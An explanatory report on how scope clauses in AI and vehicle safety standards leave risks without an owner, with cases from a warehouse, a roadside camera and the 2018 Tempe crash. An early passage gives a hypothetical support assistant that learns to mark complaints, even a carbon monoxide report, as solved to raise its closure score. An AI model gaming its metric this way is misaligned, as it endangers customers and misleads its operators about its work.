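# Scope exclusions in technical AI standards and the risks left without an owner

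## Who writes AI standards and safety frameworks, and what a scope clause does

A scope exclusion is a stated decision that a matter lies outside a document. Technical standards, laws and AI companies' safety policies all contain them. For instance, a standard on the safety of a car's electronics may leave out deliberate attacks on them because a separate standard deals with cybersecurity. Some exclusions are hand-offs, where the drafters name the other document or body that handles the matter, and some are deferrals, where they promise to cover it in a later edition, but many are neither.

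Several kinds of document now apply to artificial intelligence (AI) at once. Different people write them for different purposes, and each document has its own scope. A risk owner is a person or organisation with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. Whether a risk that one document excludes has an owner elsewhere depends a good deal on who wrote each document and how binding it is.

### Five kinds of document

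A technical standard is a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes this definition from the international standards bodies. Committees of experts write standards, and compliance is usually voluntary.

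Organisations can still be required or pressured to follow a voluntary standard. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an interview study by Roberts and Ziosi from the University of Oxford, describes several ways this can happen. A government can make the standard a legal obligation by citing it in legislation, and a large customer can demand a certificate from its suppliers. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. These pressures have been weak for AI so far. The 50 experts in the study described low take-up of AI standards, with the exception of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

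A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests and the European standards bodies write. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but must then show that it has done so. The presumption extends only to what the standard covers, so the standard's scope has direct legal weight. Roberts and Ziosi note that European standards are meant to serve this purpose for the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and that many of them derive from international standards.

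Regulators are agencies with legal powers, and they issue guidance to explain how they read the law or what evidence they will accept. Guidance does not usually bind anyone by itself, but an applicant who departs from it has to persuade the same agency that the alternative is good enough. NIST is not a regulator, and it intends its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use, although the framework looks a little like a regulator's guidance.

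A legislature passes a law, and authorities and courts enforce it. The law binds everyone within its terms, and its scope provisions determine who has duties under it.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for handling severe risks from its most capable AI models. It typically lists some dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do if a model reaches them. The company drafts and approves the framework, and can amend it. The framework has only the force of a public promise unless a law or contract adds to it.

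### The bodies that recur

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce most international standards on AI. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains that each has one member per country, so a British expert, for example, joins an ISO committee through the British Standards Institution and its "mirror" committee. Many of the experts come from companies, but only the national members vote.

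ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. ISO dates its creation to 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as its secretariat. SC 42 writes its own standards and is also responsible for guiding other committees that work on AI applications. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) counted more than 80 liaisons, or standing arrangements for sharing documents and comments.

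One of those liaisons is with ISO's road-vehicle committee, TC 22, through its subcommittee SC 32. The subcommittee covers electrical and electronic components and general system aspects of vehicles, and it wrote ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in a car's electronics.

In aviation, SAE International, an American engineering association, and the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE) work jointly on standards for AI in aircraft and air traffic systems, through SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114. The regulators are the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Much of what they oversee needs prior approval, meaning that a product may not be used until an authority has accepted the evidence for it. Their guidance therefore carries more weight than its legal status alone would suggest.

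CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, drafts the standards meant to support the EU AI Act. It shares some work with SC 42, which formed a group in late 2022 to look for projects the two committees could develop together.

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. They also send people to standards committees, but they decide the scope of their own safety frameworks without needing a committee's approval.

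### What the drafting rules ask of a scope clause

A scope clause states what a standard or framework does and does not apply to. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives sets the rules for drafting this clause in international standards. The 2021 edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) requires every standard to have a scope as Clause 1, short enough to serve as an abstract. Drafters must word it as a series of statements of fact, using set phrases such as "This document does not apply to". In a standard with several parts, the scope of each part defines only that part.

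The scope clause is normative, meaning that it is part of the standard's operative text, but it must not contain requirements, permissions or recommendations. An exclusion can therefore state that a subject is outside the standard, but it cannot require anyone to address that subject elsewhere.

Drafters also do not have to list everything they leave out. The rules provide for exclusions where the title or wording might lead a reader to think a subject is covered. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1 describes a project on functional safety and AI, which SC 42 approved in 2020, as covering three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and the use of AI to design safety functions. An office chatbot fits none of them, so it is out of scope even though the description does not explicitly exclude it.

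Laws and company frameworks follow no common drafting rules. A law normally has an article on scope, but readers of a company framework often have to infer its scope from the list of risks the company commits to tracking.

### How a committee's mandate limits a standard before drafting begins

Committee scopes set much of a standard's boundary before drafting begins. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) requires each committee to have a scope that states the exact limits of its work. Each organisation's technical management board, which oversees its committees, approves the scope of each technical committee. A parent committee sets the scope of a subcommittee within the limits of its own. Every project must fit within the scope of the committee that takes it on.

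If a committee's scope excludes a topic that falls within the scope of another ISO or IEC technical committee, the text must name that other committee. This rule does not apply when no other committee covers the topic. The rules in Part 2 for the scope of a standard contain no equivalent.

A committee with a broad scope does not have to write a standard on everything within it. Under the ISO/IEC rules for product committees, a scope that mentions no particular aspect covers the whole subject. A note adds that this creates no need to prepare a document, and means only that if one proves necessary, only that committee will prepare it. SC 42 has a similarly open scope. The text ISO publishes begins "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence" and lists no exclusions. Few AI topics can lie outside it, but whether SC 42 writes a standard on any one of them is a separate decision.

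That decision goes to a ballot of the committee's participating members, the national bodies with an active role in its work. Two-thirds of those voting must approve a new project, and at least four or five of the members in favour, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to work on it. If the drafters later agree that the document needs a wider scope, the committee must confirm this by another two-thirds majority.

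Mandates can change. In April 2020, for example, SC 42 extended the remit of its working group on big data to all data related to AI. The threshold is higher for a proposal that fits no existing committee. Either a committee's scope has to grow, or ISO or IEC has to set up a new committee. A new committee needs the support of two-thirds of the voting national bodies, and at least five of them must commit to active work.

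### Ordinary reasons for a boundary

Some scope boundaries result from the need for consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interested party on a substantial issue. Consensus does not require unanimity, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. But a draft standard fails a formal ballot if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. A project also faces automatic cancellation if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A group with one contested chapter therefore has an incentive to drop it and save the rest. The group can also settle for a Technical Specification, a document for subjects that are still developing.

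Expertise is another constraint. Specialists in braking systems may know little about training neural networks, and the reverse is at least as likely. A project normally cannot start until several countries have nominated experts, so a topic with few specialists in the national bodies may never reach drafting. The management board can lower the required number of countries when only a few have the expertise.

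Roberts and Ziosi go further and argue that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on well-established problems, while newer and faster institutions write the detailed specifications for leading-edge technical questions. Their evidence comes from one case, bias in large language models, which they do not present as representative of every AI risk. Still, their proposal would divide the work between institutions and make standards narrower by design.

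A committee may also lack a way to test what it would like to require. If a standard requires suppliers to state a value but does not set that value, Part 2 of the Directives requires the drafters to specify how to measure it. For many properties of AI systems, there is no agreed way to do this. NIST warned in 2024 that standards written before the science is ready may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. It judged terminology, risk management and methods for testing bias to be among the topics at least partly ready for standards work, and interpretability (explaining how a model arrives at its output) to be among those that first needed significant foundational research.

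Readiness explains only part of the pattern, though. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) describes a later survey of the field, which found standards lacking, insufficient or fragmented on both human interaction with AI and bias. NIST had classed the first of these areas as immature, but not the second.

Finally, committees limit their scope to avoid overlapping with each other's work. Under a 1976 agreement, IEC covers electrical and electronic engineering, ISO covers other fields, and the two settle unclear cases by mutual agreement. Anyone who proposes new work has to list the relevant existing documents and point out possible overlaps. If another committee already has similar work in its scope, the proposer must word the new scope to distinguish the two. These rules are meant to prevent two standards from setting conflicting requirements for the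 same component, since a manufacturer could not meet both.

### Hazard, risk and alignment failure

In product safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A bottle of bleach under the sink is a hazard, and the risk depends on whether small children live in the house and how badly the bleach would hurt them. Management standards define risk more broadly. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes a lost contract as well as an injury. Two documents can therefore both claim to cover "risk" but define it differently.

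An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, even though no component has broken. Suppose a boiler manufacturer trains a support assistant to close a larger share of complaints within a day. During training, the assistant learns to send a general advice page and mark the case as solved, because that closes complaints fastest. It later responds the same way to a report of a carbon monoxide alarm.

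The company wanted its customers to get help, but the score it used in training rewarded closed cases. The servers were running, the code did what the programmers wrote, and nobody had attacked the system. The assistant also read the message correctly, so this was not an ordinary performance error. The hazard is an assistant that can close a safety report before any person has read it. The risk depends on how often such reports arrive, how often the assistant closes them unread, and how serious the resulting injuries could be.

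## When a risk has no owner

At the boiler manufacturer, the risk owner would be the person who has to deal with an assistant that closes carbon monoxide reports before anybody has read them. ISO's definition of a risk owner requires both accountability and authority, and goes back to ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary from 2009. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the guidance standard known as ISO/IEC 27005, keeps the definition unchanged. ISO's *Management du risque* (2022), the French edition of the current vocabulary, ISO 31073, has a nearly identical entry. The company's head of customer service could own the risk, but only if they can have the assistant retrained or switched off, because accountability without that authority does not meet the definition.

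The definition does not settle who owns a risk that two organisations create together, as can happen when several companies contribute to one product. ISO 31073 covers "risks faced by organizations", according to the scope clause in its British edition, BSI's *Risk management* (2022), so each organisation looks for owners for the risks to its own objectives.

### Managing a risk and checking that someone manages it

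People use "owner" loosely for two roles. One is the party that manages the risk by changing whatever creates it, for example by moving a walkway, retraining a model or turning down an order. The other is the body that sets the rule the first party must follow and checks that it does.

British workplace law separates the duty to control a risk from the job of enforcing that duty. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces this duty in many workplaces but does not assess or reduce the risk for the employer. Its stated central principle is that those who create risks are best placed to control them. HSE also oversees the supply of machinery and other products for use at work.

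The split exists for practical reasons. The employer knows the site but pays for every precaution, which is a motive to underestimate the risk. An inspector has no such motive but cannot watch the floor every day.

A standards committee can write a rule, but it cannot order a company to stop, and no company has to send it test results. A standard that covers a risk therefore does not give the risk an owner until a law, a regulator or a customer puts the standard to use.

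### A test in three parts

A foreseeable risk has an owner when a single body is responsible for it, has authority over those who create it, and demands evidence from them.

A body has charge of a risk if a law, a contract or a formal mandate makes it responsible for that risk. A broadly worded duty can be enough if an ordinary reading of it covers the risk. Publishing papers on robot accidents does not give a university laboratory charge of them. Authority means the power to make the people who create the risk change what they do, or stop. The demand for evidence matters because a body with a clear mandate and strong powers may still never ask for a test result, and it will then learn of the risk from an accident.

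A single body has to meet all three conditions. Suppose a committee publishes a test method, a ministry has the power to ban products, and a laboratory runs tests for whoever pays. None of them has to act on what the others know. If the ministry is responsible for the risk and requires the laboratory's report before a product can be sold, it meets all three conditions, even though others wrote the method and ran the tests.

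A company's internal safety board can also count as a risk's owner if it is responsible for the risk, can block a release and sees the results. But management can abolish the board, so it matters whether an owner is inside or outside the company, as well as whether one exists.

The test needs a fairly specific risk, because "AI risk" is too broad to say whether anyone is in charge of it. A body can also meet all three conditions and still do the job badly.

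### Five ways to leave a risk without an owner

Sometimes every relevant standard excludes a risk. A machinery standard may exclude planning software because its drafters consider it information technology, while a software standard may exclude physical injury because its drafters consider it a machinery matter. Both decisions are reasonable, and the gap is visible only to someone who compares the two scope clauses, which few people have a reason to do.

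A committee may also defer the subject without setting a date, and until it acts, nobody has to produce evidence under the standard. Aviation committees, for instance, have left some machine-learning techniques to later editions. A deferral does less damage where a product needs prior approval, since the authority can refuse the technique until there is a method for checking it. Elsewhere, companies can sell the product in the meantime. Setting a date would at least let outsiders see when the committee had missed it.

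A standard can leave a matter to another standard, but this works only if the other document exists and its scope includes the matter. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, relies on such hand-offs to other vehicle standards. In a 2025 notice, MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, described plans for a standard on industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, that would leave the integration of robots into a particular application to a Part 2. At that stage, Part 1 was itself only a proposal.

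In other cases a document names the risk but requires nothing to be done about it. A company may list a danger as "under observation" without attaching a test, threshold or action. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar gap for misuse. Developers increasingly publish model cards, which are short accounts of a model's intended uses and limits, but most organisations still do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

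The hardest risks to spot come from interactions between components, because anyone who reads the documents one by one will find every component covered. Each component has an owner who has tested it and found it safe, but nobody is responsible for what happens when the components work together.

### Residual, accepted and unknown risks

An unowned risk can look like other things that risk managers deal with, such as residual risk. ISO/IEC define residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment, meaning after somebody has taken steps to modify it. A guard on a bench saw, for example, leaves some chance of a cut finger, but somebody chose the guard and can be asked whether the remaining danger is tolerable.

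An accepted risk is one that somebody has made an informed decision to take. A company can leave the risk untreated and still own it, but the risk remains subject to monitoring and review. When a risk is unowned, nobody has made that decision, so nobody has a reason to review the risk later.

Companies can also share a risk through insurance or another contract. ISO/IEC define risk sharing as an agreed distribution of the risk, and note that the extent of sharing can depend on how clear and reliable the arrangement is. A supplier's disclaimer is weak evidence of sharing if the people who end up with the risk have never read it.

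The test does not apply to unknown risks. ISO/IEC note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. No one can be responsible for a specific danger that nobody has thought of, although a body can be responsible for looking for new ones. Once someone describes the danger publicly, it becomes foreseeable and the test applies.

AI companies have made it harder to tell accepted risks from unowned ones. Mature safety-critical industries compare inherent risk, before any precautions, with residual risk, which remains after them. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many frontier developers instead estimate marginal risk, which is the increase over some baseline, such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. If the baseline rises with each release, the total risk can grow without anyone detecting it. No one will have accepted that total, even if each company accepted its own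 small increase.

### The "responsibility gap" in philosophy

Philosophers use a similar term, "responsibility gap", for a different problem. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for the machine while it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do.

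Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift changed its own settings after installation. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

Matthias's argument is about whom to blame after something goes wrong, but a risk can be unowned for years before that happens, or without it ever happening. Suppose a building inspectorate were responsible for lift delays and could demand records of waiting times and order a lift out of service. The risk would have an owner, but Matthias's argument would be just as strong or weak as before. It can also be easy to say who is to blame when a risk has no owner, as when a foreman takes the guard off a saw in a country with no safety inspectors.

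Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat Matthias's problem as one of four gaps, the culpability gap. They also doubt that learning machines created it, since bureaucracies and companies already divide decisions among so many people that no individual is clearly at fault. Their "active responsibility gap" comes closest to an unowned risk, because both concern prevention. It arises when the people who design or use AI are not aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their moral obligations. But an engineer may be all three and still lack the authority to halt a release.

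In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a recent reply to Matthias, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They argue that whoever deploys an agent has a duty to set its rules and limits in advance, including when it must refer a matter to a human. Afterwards, that person owes an explanation for what the agent did, even if they were not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. This seems a good answer to part of Matthias's worry, but it does not ensure that any outside body asks for evidence beforehand. The paper's main example is also simpler than many industrial systems, which often have several people in charge. It has only one, a research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence.

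### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse uses forty mobile robots. The robot maker has fitted each with a laser scanner that stops the robot when a person comes near. The maker licenses a general-purpose AI model from a model company to plan the robots' routes. The site operator employs the staff and sets a target for pallets moved per hour. A workplace regulator can inspect the site.

The operator raises the target. The model starts parking waiting robots along the marked walkway by the loading dock, because this shortens their next trip. Staff find the walkway full and step into the lane that forklift trucks use. Every robot stops for people as it should, but a forklift truck could hit someone.

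The robot maker is responsible for the robot as sold. HSE's *Review of key machinery safety standards and guidance* explains that, in British law, regulations from 2008 require suppliers to design and build machinery to essential health and safety requirements, while regulations from 1998 require employers to provide work equipment that is safe, suitable and maintained. The maker can show that the scanner works, but it has no authority over the layout of the site, including where the forklift lane runs.

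The model company has excluded the risk in its terms, much as real companies do. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the documentation for a family of models that plan tasks and coordinate robots, makes developers responsible for keeping the environment around the robot safe. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The models can detect people and are meant to stop work when someone enters their operating area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

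These warnings are sensible, since the company cannot see its customers' sites. In the hypothetical warehouse, however, the customer is the robot maker, and the site operator never signed the licence. The robot maker may reason that the scanner does the safety-critical work and the route planner only saves time.

A similar argument could arise under the EU's Machinery Regulation. According to *UK machinery legislation*, a page by the law firm Gowling WLG, the regulation requires third-party assessment for safety components that have self-evolving, machine-learning behaviour and ensure safety functions, and for machinery that embeds such systems. A planner that only chooses routes would probably not count as ensuring a safety function.

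That leaves the site operator and the regulator. In Britain the operator, as the employer, is responsible for the risk. It also controls the floor, where it can lower the target, move the walkway or switch the robots off. It has much less control over the model. Google published the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 on 30 July 2026, deprecated version 1.6 on 31 August and has since shut it down. Google advised developers to upgrade by changing the model's name in their code. An operator whose robots depended on the old version could be left with a risk assessment for a planner that is no longer available.

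On paper, the forklift risk has an owner. A British regulator in HSE's position is responsible for it under general workplace law, has authority over both the employer and the machinery's supplier, and requires a risk assessment.

In practice, whether the risk has an owner depends largely on what the inspector asks for. The scanner's certificate and the original traffic plan may both be in order, but neither covers a queue of parked robots. If the inspector checks only those documents, the third condition fails and no one owns the interaction between planner and site. The condition holds if the inspector also asks how the planner behaves at the new target and after each software update, although the operator may have to get the answer from a model company that has no obligation to provide it.

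HSE commissioned a study of gaps in machinery standards and guidance, partly because of autonomous mobile robots and the possible use of AI in machinery safety. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. In the United States, *Robotics*, a page from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, lists general standards, such as those on machine guarding, but none specific to the robotics industry. Where no general workplace duty exists, every private party in this example could have a defensible reason to leave the forklift risk to someone else.

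### Boundaries in reused and modular systems

The warehouse is one example of a wider problem. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of AI risk management and listed drawing boundaries as an open problem. A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation determine its role in relation to the AI system, for example as a provider, producer or customer. Frontier AI blurs these roles. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are both producers and providers, and a customer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) begins to look like a producer.

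The review found little guidance on how to set the scope of risk management for a system assembled from several vendors' parts. There are proposals for an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of what a system contains, but there is no standard way, when setting the scope, to list a system's dependencies or record who is responsible for what at each interface. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that this creates blind spots where the parts join and weakens accountability further down the supply chain.

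For the warehouse, a list of interface responsibilities might fit on one page. It would name who warns the operator before the planner changes, who tests the planner and the robots together on the warehouse floor, who can halt all forty robots at once, and who keeps the route logs for an inspector. None of this is technically difficult, but without a standard form, the contracts will cover only the points the lawyers think of.

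Sorting AI systems into legal or risk categories can make scoping quicker, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that a poor category leads to a poor scope, and that companies may game the definitions. General-purpose models are especially hard to fit into one category. A company that classed the warehouse planner as logistics software, for instance, might well treat it as low-risk.

The review does not measure how often any of this leads to harm, and its list of problems is meant to be illustrative. It classes the boundary problem as a challenge to traditional risk management rather than a lack of scientific consensus. If that is right, understanding the models better will not be enough to solve it, and somebody will have to negotiate and write down who does what. Ziosi and colleagues assign the problem to regulators, upstream and downstream developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies,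 without saying which of them should act first.

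## Boundaries by cause of failure: road vehicles

The car industry sorts its safety work by what causes a hazard. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. If a chip in the brake controller failed, the problem falls under ISO 26262. If every component worked but the camera could not make out a dark coat at night, it falls under ISO 21448. If an intruder tampered with the car's software, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a car that use AI.

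One ISO subcommittee, TC 22/SC 32, prepared all four documents, working with SAE International on the cybersecurity standard. Its drafters could read and refer to each other's scope clauses, so gaps should be rarer among them than between, say, a machinery standard and a software standard.

### Malfunction: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard on the safety of electronic systems, to road vehicles. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. A malfunction can result from a random hardware failure, such as a worn-out memory cell, or a systematic failure, such as a programming mistake present in every car of the same model. Engineers look for hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and set safety goals. Each goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements.

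ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series production road vehicles other than mopeds. It excludes fire, electric shock, toxicity and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them. It also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when it has no fault. For example, an emergency brake designed to recognise pedestrians at 20 metres has not malfunctioned if it does so reliably, even if the car needs 40 metres to stop.

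This exclusion dates from the first edition. A marked-up copy of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) shows that the 2011 text applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg and excluded nominal performance. The 2018 revision extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles, but Part 3 kept the exclusion. The exclusion probably mattered little while a human driver watched the road, but it matters much more once electronics take over that task.

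### Shortcomings without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 26262 assumes that a system's intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is wrong. ISO (2022) published it as a full standard after a provisional version in 2019. The standard uses the term "safety of the intended functionality" for its subject and "functional insufficiencies" for the shortcomings that threaten it.

A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the equipment can do, such as a camera's short range. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples include a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. Both stay dormant until a specific feature of the traffic situation, called a "triggering condition", activates them.

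The standard applies where safety depends on the car's awareness of its surroundings and that awareness comes from complex sensors and algorithms. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a hands-free assistant steers. It also covers communication with a remote operator or a back office if that communication can affect the car's decisions and lead to a hazard.

Most of the standard's exclusions are risks that other standards cover. A table in the introduction lists electronic faults under ISO 26262, attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, and eye damage from a laser sensor under IEC 60825. The standard is also not meant for older functions with trusted test methods, such as airbags. But it excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, and the table has no row for it. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool the hands-on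 sensor might count as feature abuse or as foreseeable misuse. A carmaker that preferred the first reading would have no other document to follow.

### Attack: ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. It rates risk by combining how feasible an attack is with how much it would harm a road user.

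The standard covers the vehicle itself. Back-end servers and other external systems "can be considered" but are out of scope. If an attacker takes over the server that sends out a carmaker's software updates, the standard covers how each car checks an update but leaves protecting the server to others. It also applies only to series production vehicles, meaning "not a prototype".

The standard partly addresses the problem of interfaces within the supply chain. One clause sets requirements for assigning cybersecurity responsibilities between a customer and a supplier, and the standard defines an "interface agreement" for this purpose. No such agreement covered the planner and the robots in the warehouse example. But the arrangement only works between companies when one buys from the other.

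### AI elements: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to its abstract, it addresses undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle caused by AI elements within it. The cause may be a random hardware error, a systematic error or an output that is not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance falls outside ISO 21448 because it does not need situational awareness.

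The introduction puts hazard analysis and risk analysis out of scope. This is a proper hand-off because ISO names the documents that cover them, namely ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving. For example, engineers who train a pedestrian detector receive a safety requirement from colleagues who analysed the whole vehicle, and must show that the detector meets it. If those colleagues overlooked a hazard, the detector's own safety work is unlikely to reveal it.

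The drafters also concluded that they could not set detailed requirements, because uses of AI in cars vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Instead, they ask each project for an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI elements are safe enough. This leaves companies much freedom to decide what evidence is enough.

Three more exclusions concern AI directly. One is that the document deals mainly with machine learning as a class and does not go into the details of particular methods, such as the deep neural networks that most carmakers use to recognise objects. The annexes narrow this gap by discussing performance metrics and how to identify software units within a neural network, and BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) narrows it further by applying the framework to an object detector.

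The document also provides no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Its clause on confidence in the tools that engineers use to develop AI models covers, in general terms, a program that labels training images automatically. The clause does not cover an AI assistant that writes ordinary braking code, because the finished brake controller contains no AI element. That risk fits most naturally under ISO 26262, which has guidance on software tools, but the current edition dates from 2018, well before anyone used language models to write production code.

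The third exclusion concerns AI outside the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the interaction between a car's AI and external AI elements that affect safety, but not the development of those elements. They "can conform to domain-specific safety guidance", and where none exists, their developers can use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference. In ISO documents, "can" expresses a possibility, "should" a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The quoted wording therefore neither requires nor recommends conformity, and it names no guidance document. It seems to hand off responsibility for the external elements without assigning it to anyone.

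### The revision under way in 2026

On 10 February 2026, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. Proposals to replace it with a new two-part specification failed, and ISO recorded one of them as abandoned on 16 March. By then the committee had chosen to pursue a full International Standard, ISO 8800, instead. A proposal for it appeared on 3 March, and the committee registered two parts as new projects on 7 October.

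ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements that apply to any technology or application, and later parts on specific methods such as machine learning will build on them. This makes the exclusion of particular methods close to a deferral, although the later parts have no dates. Under the ISO/IEC rules on project length, the drafters of the two registered parts have until roughly autumn 2029, unless they get an extension.

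The new scope text refers to "AI errors" in series production vehicles. It does not mention AI outside the vehicle, either to include interaction with it or to exclude its development. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter paragraph, and a scope is easy to change at this stage. But ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly includes the interaction, and if the final text does not, readers will have to decide for themselves whether it is covered.

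### A roadside camera that misses a cyclist

At a hypothetical junction, parked lorries hide the cycle lane from approaching cars. The city installs a roadside camera with an AI model that detects cyclists and broadcasts their positions. The model misses a cyclist, so an automated car receives no warning, turns across the lane and hits her.

Under ISO 21448, the carmaker has to evaluate information from infrastructure if it can affect safety. One of ISO's examples is a car park where the building and the car detect objects jointly. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise gives object detection outside the vehicle as an example of a direct effect on safety. A carmaker that follows these documents has to consider what the car will do when a message from the infrastructure is wrong or missing.

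A false alarm is fairly easy to handle, because the car can slow down and check with its own sensors. A missed cyclist is harder. The city put up the camera because cars cannot see into that lane, so the car cannot check for itself whether the lane is empty. The carmaker can still avoid relying on the camera by programming the car to treat "no cyclist reported" as no information and to creep forward as it would at any blind junction. If the car instead drives faster because the lane seems clear, the carmaker has made a safety decision depend on the city's model.

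None of the four standards assigns responsibility for the model itself. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes its development. ISO/SAE 21434 would cover the car's defences against a forged message, but the roadside computer is an external system and this error involved no attacker. For hazards from active infrastructure, the table in ISO 21448 lists that standard itself, ISO 26262, ISO 20077 and the IEC 61508 series. Of these, IEC 61508 is the most likely to apply to the roadside computer, but it began as a standard for conventional electronics, and the computer's electronics worked.

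A vehicle regulator has authority over the carmaker but usually none over the city's supplier. The city can demand test results in its contract with the supplier, and it meets all three conditions of the test if it also accepts responsibility for the junction's safety and can switch the camera off. Whether the city meets them depends on the people who wrote the tender, who may have bought the camera to count traffic and added the broadcast later.

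A cloud model can also cause harm without sending anything to a moving car. ISO gives field monitoring outside the vehicle as an example of an indirect effect on safety. Suppose a carmaker uses a model to pick out near misses from its fleet's recordings, and the model discards those that involve wheelchairs. Engineers never see these near misses, so the cars keep making the same mistake. Ownership of the risk is simpler here because the carmaker both runs the model and makes the cars, but ISO/PAS 8800 still excludes the model's development.

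### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own developmental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

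The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings, the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other", and so could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, according to the board's presentation, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, the situation exceeded what the system's specification allowed it to respond to.

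Little of this looks like a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262. The sensors detected her, and the software ran as written. The unstable classification is a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448. The developers also had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk, which is an insufficiency of specification almost as clear as ISO's example of the uncommon road sign. Uber later told the board that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which supports the view that the design was the problem.

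Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but this was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. ISO 21448 covers this kind of inattention as foreseeable misuse, although its examples concern customers, and she was an employee whose job was to supervise a test.

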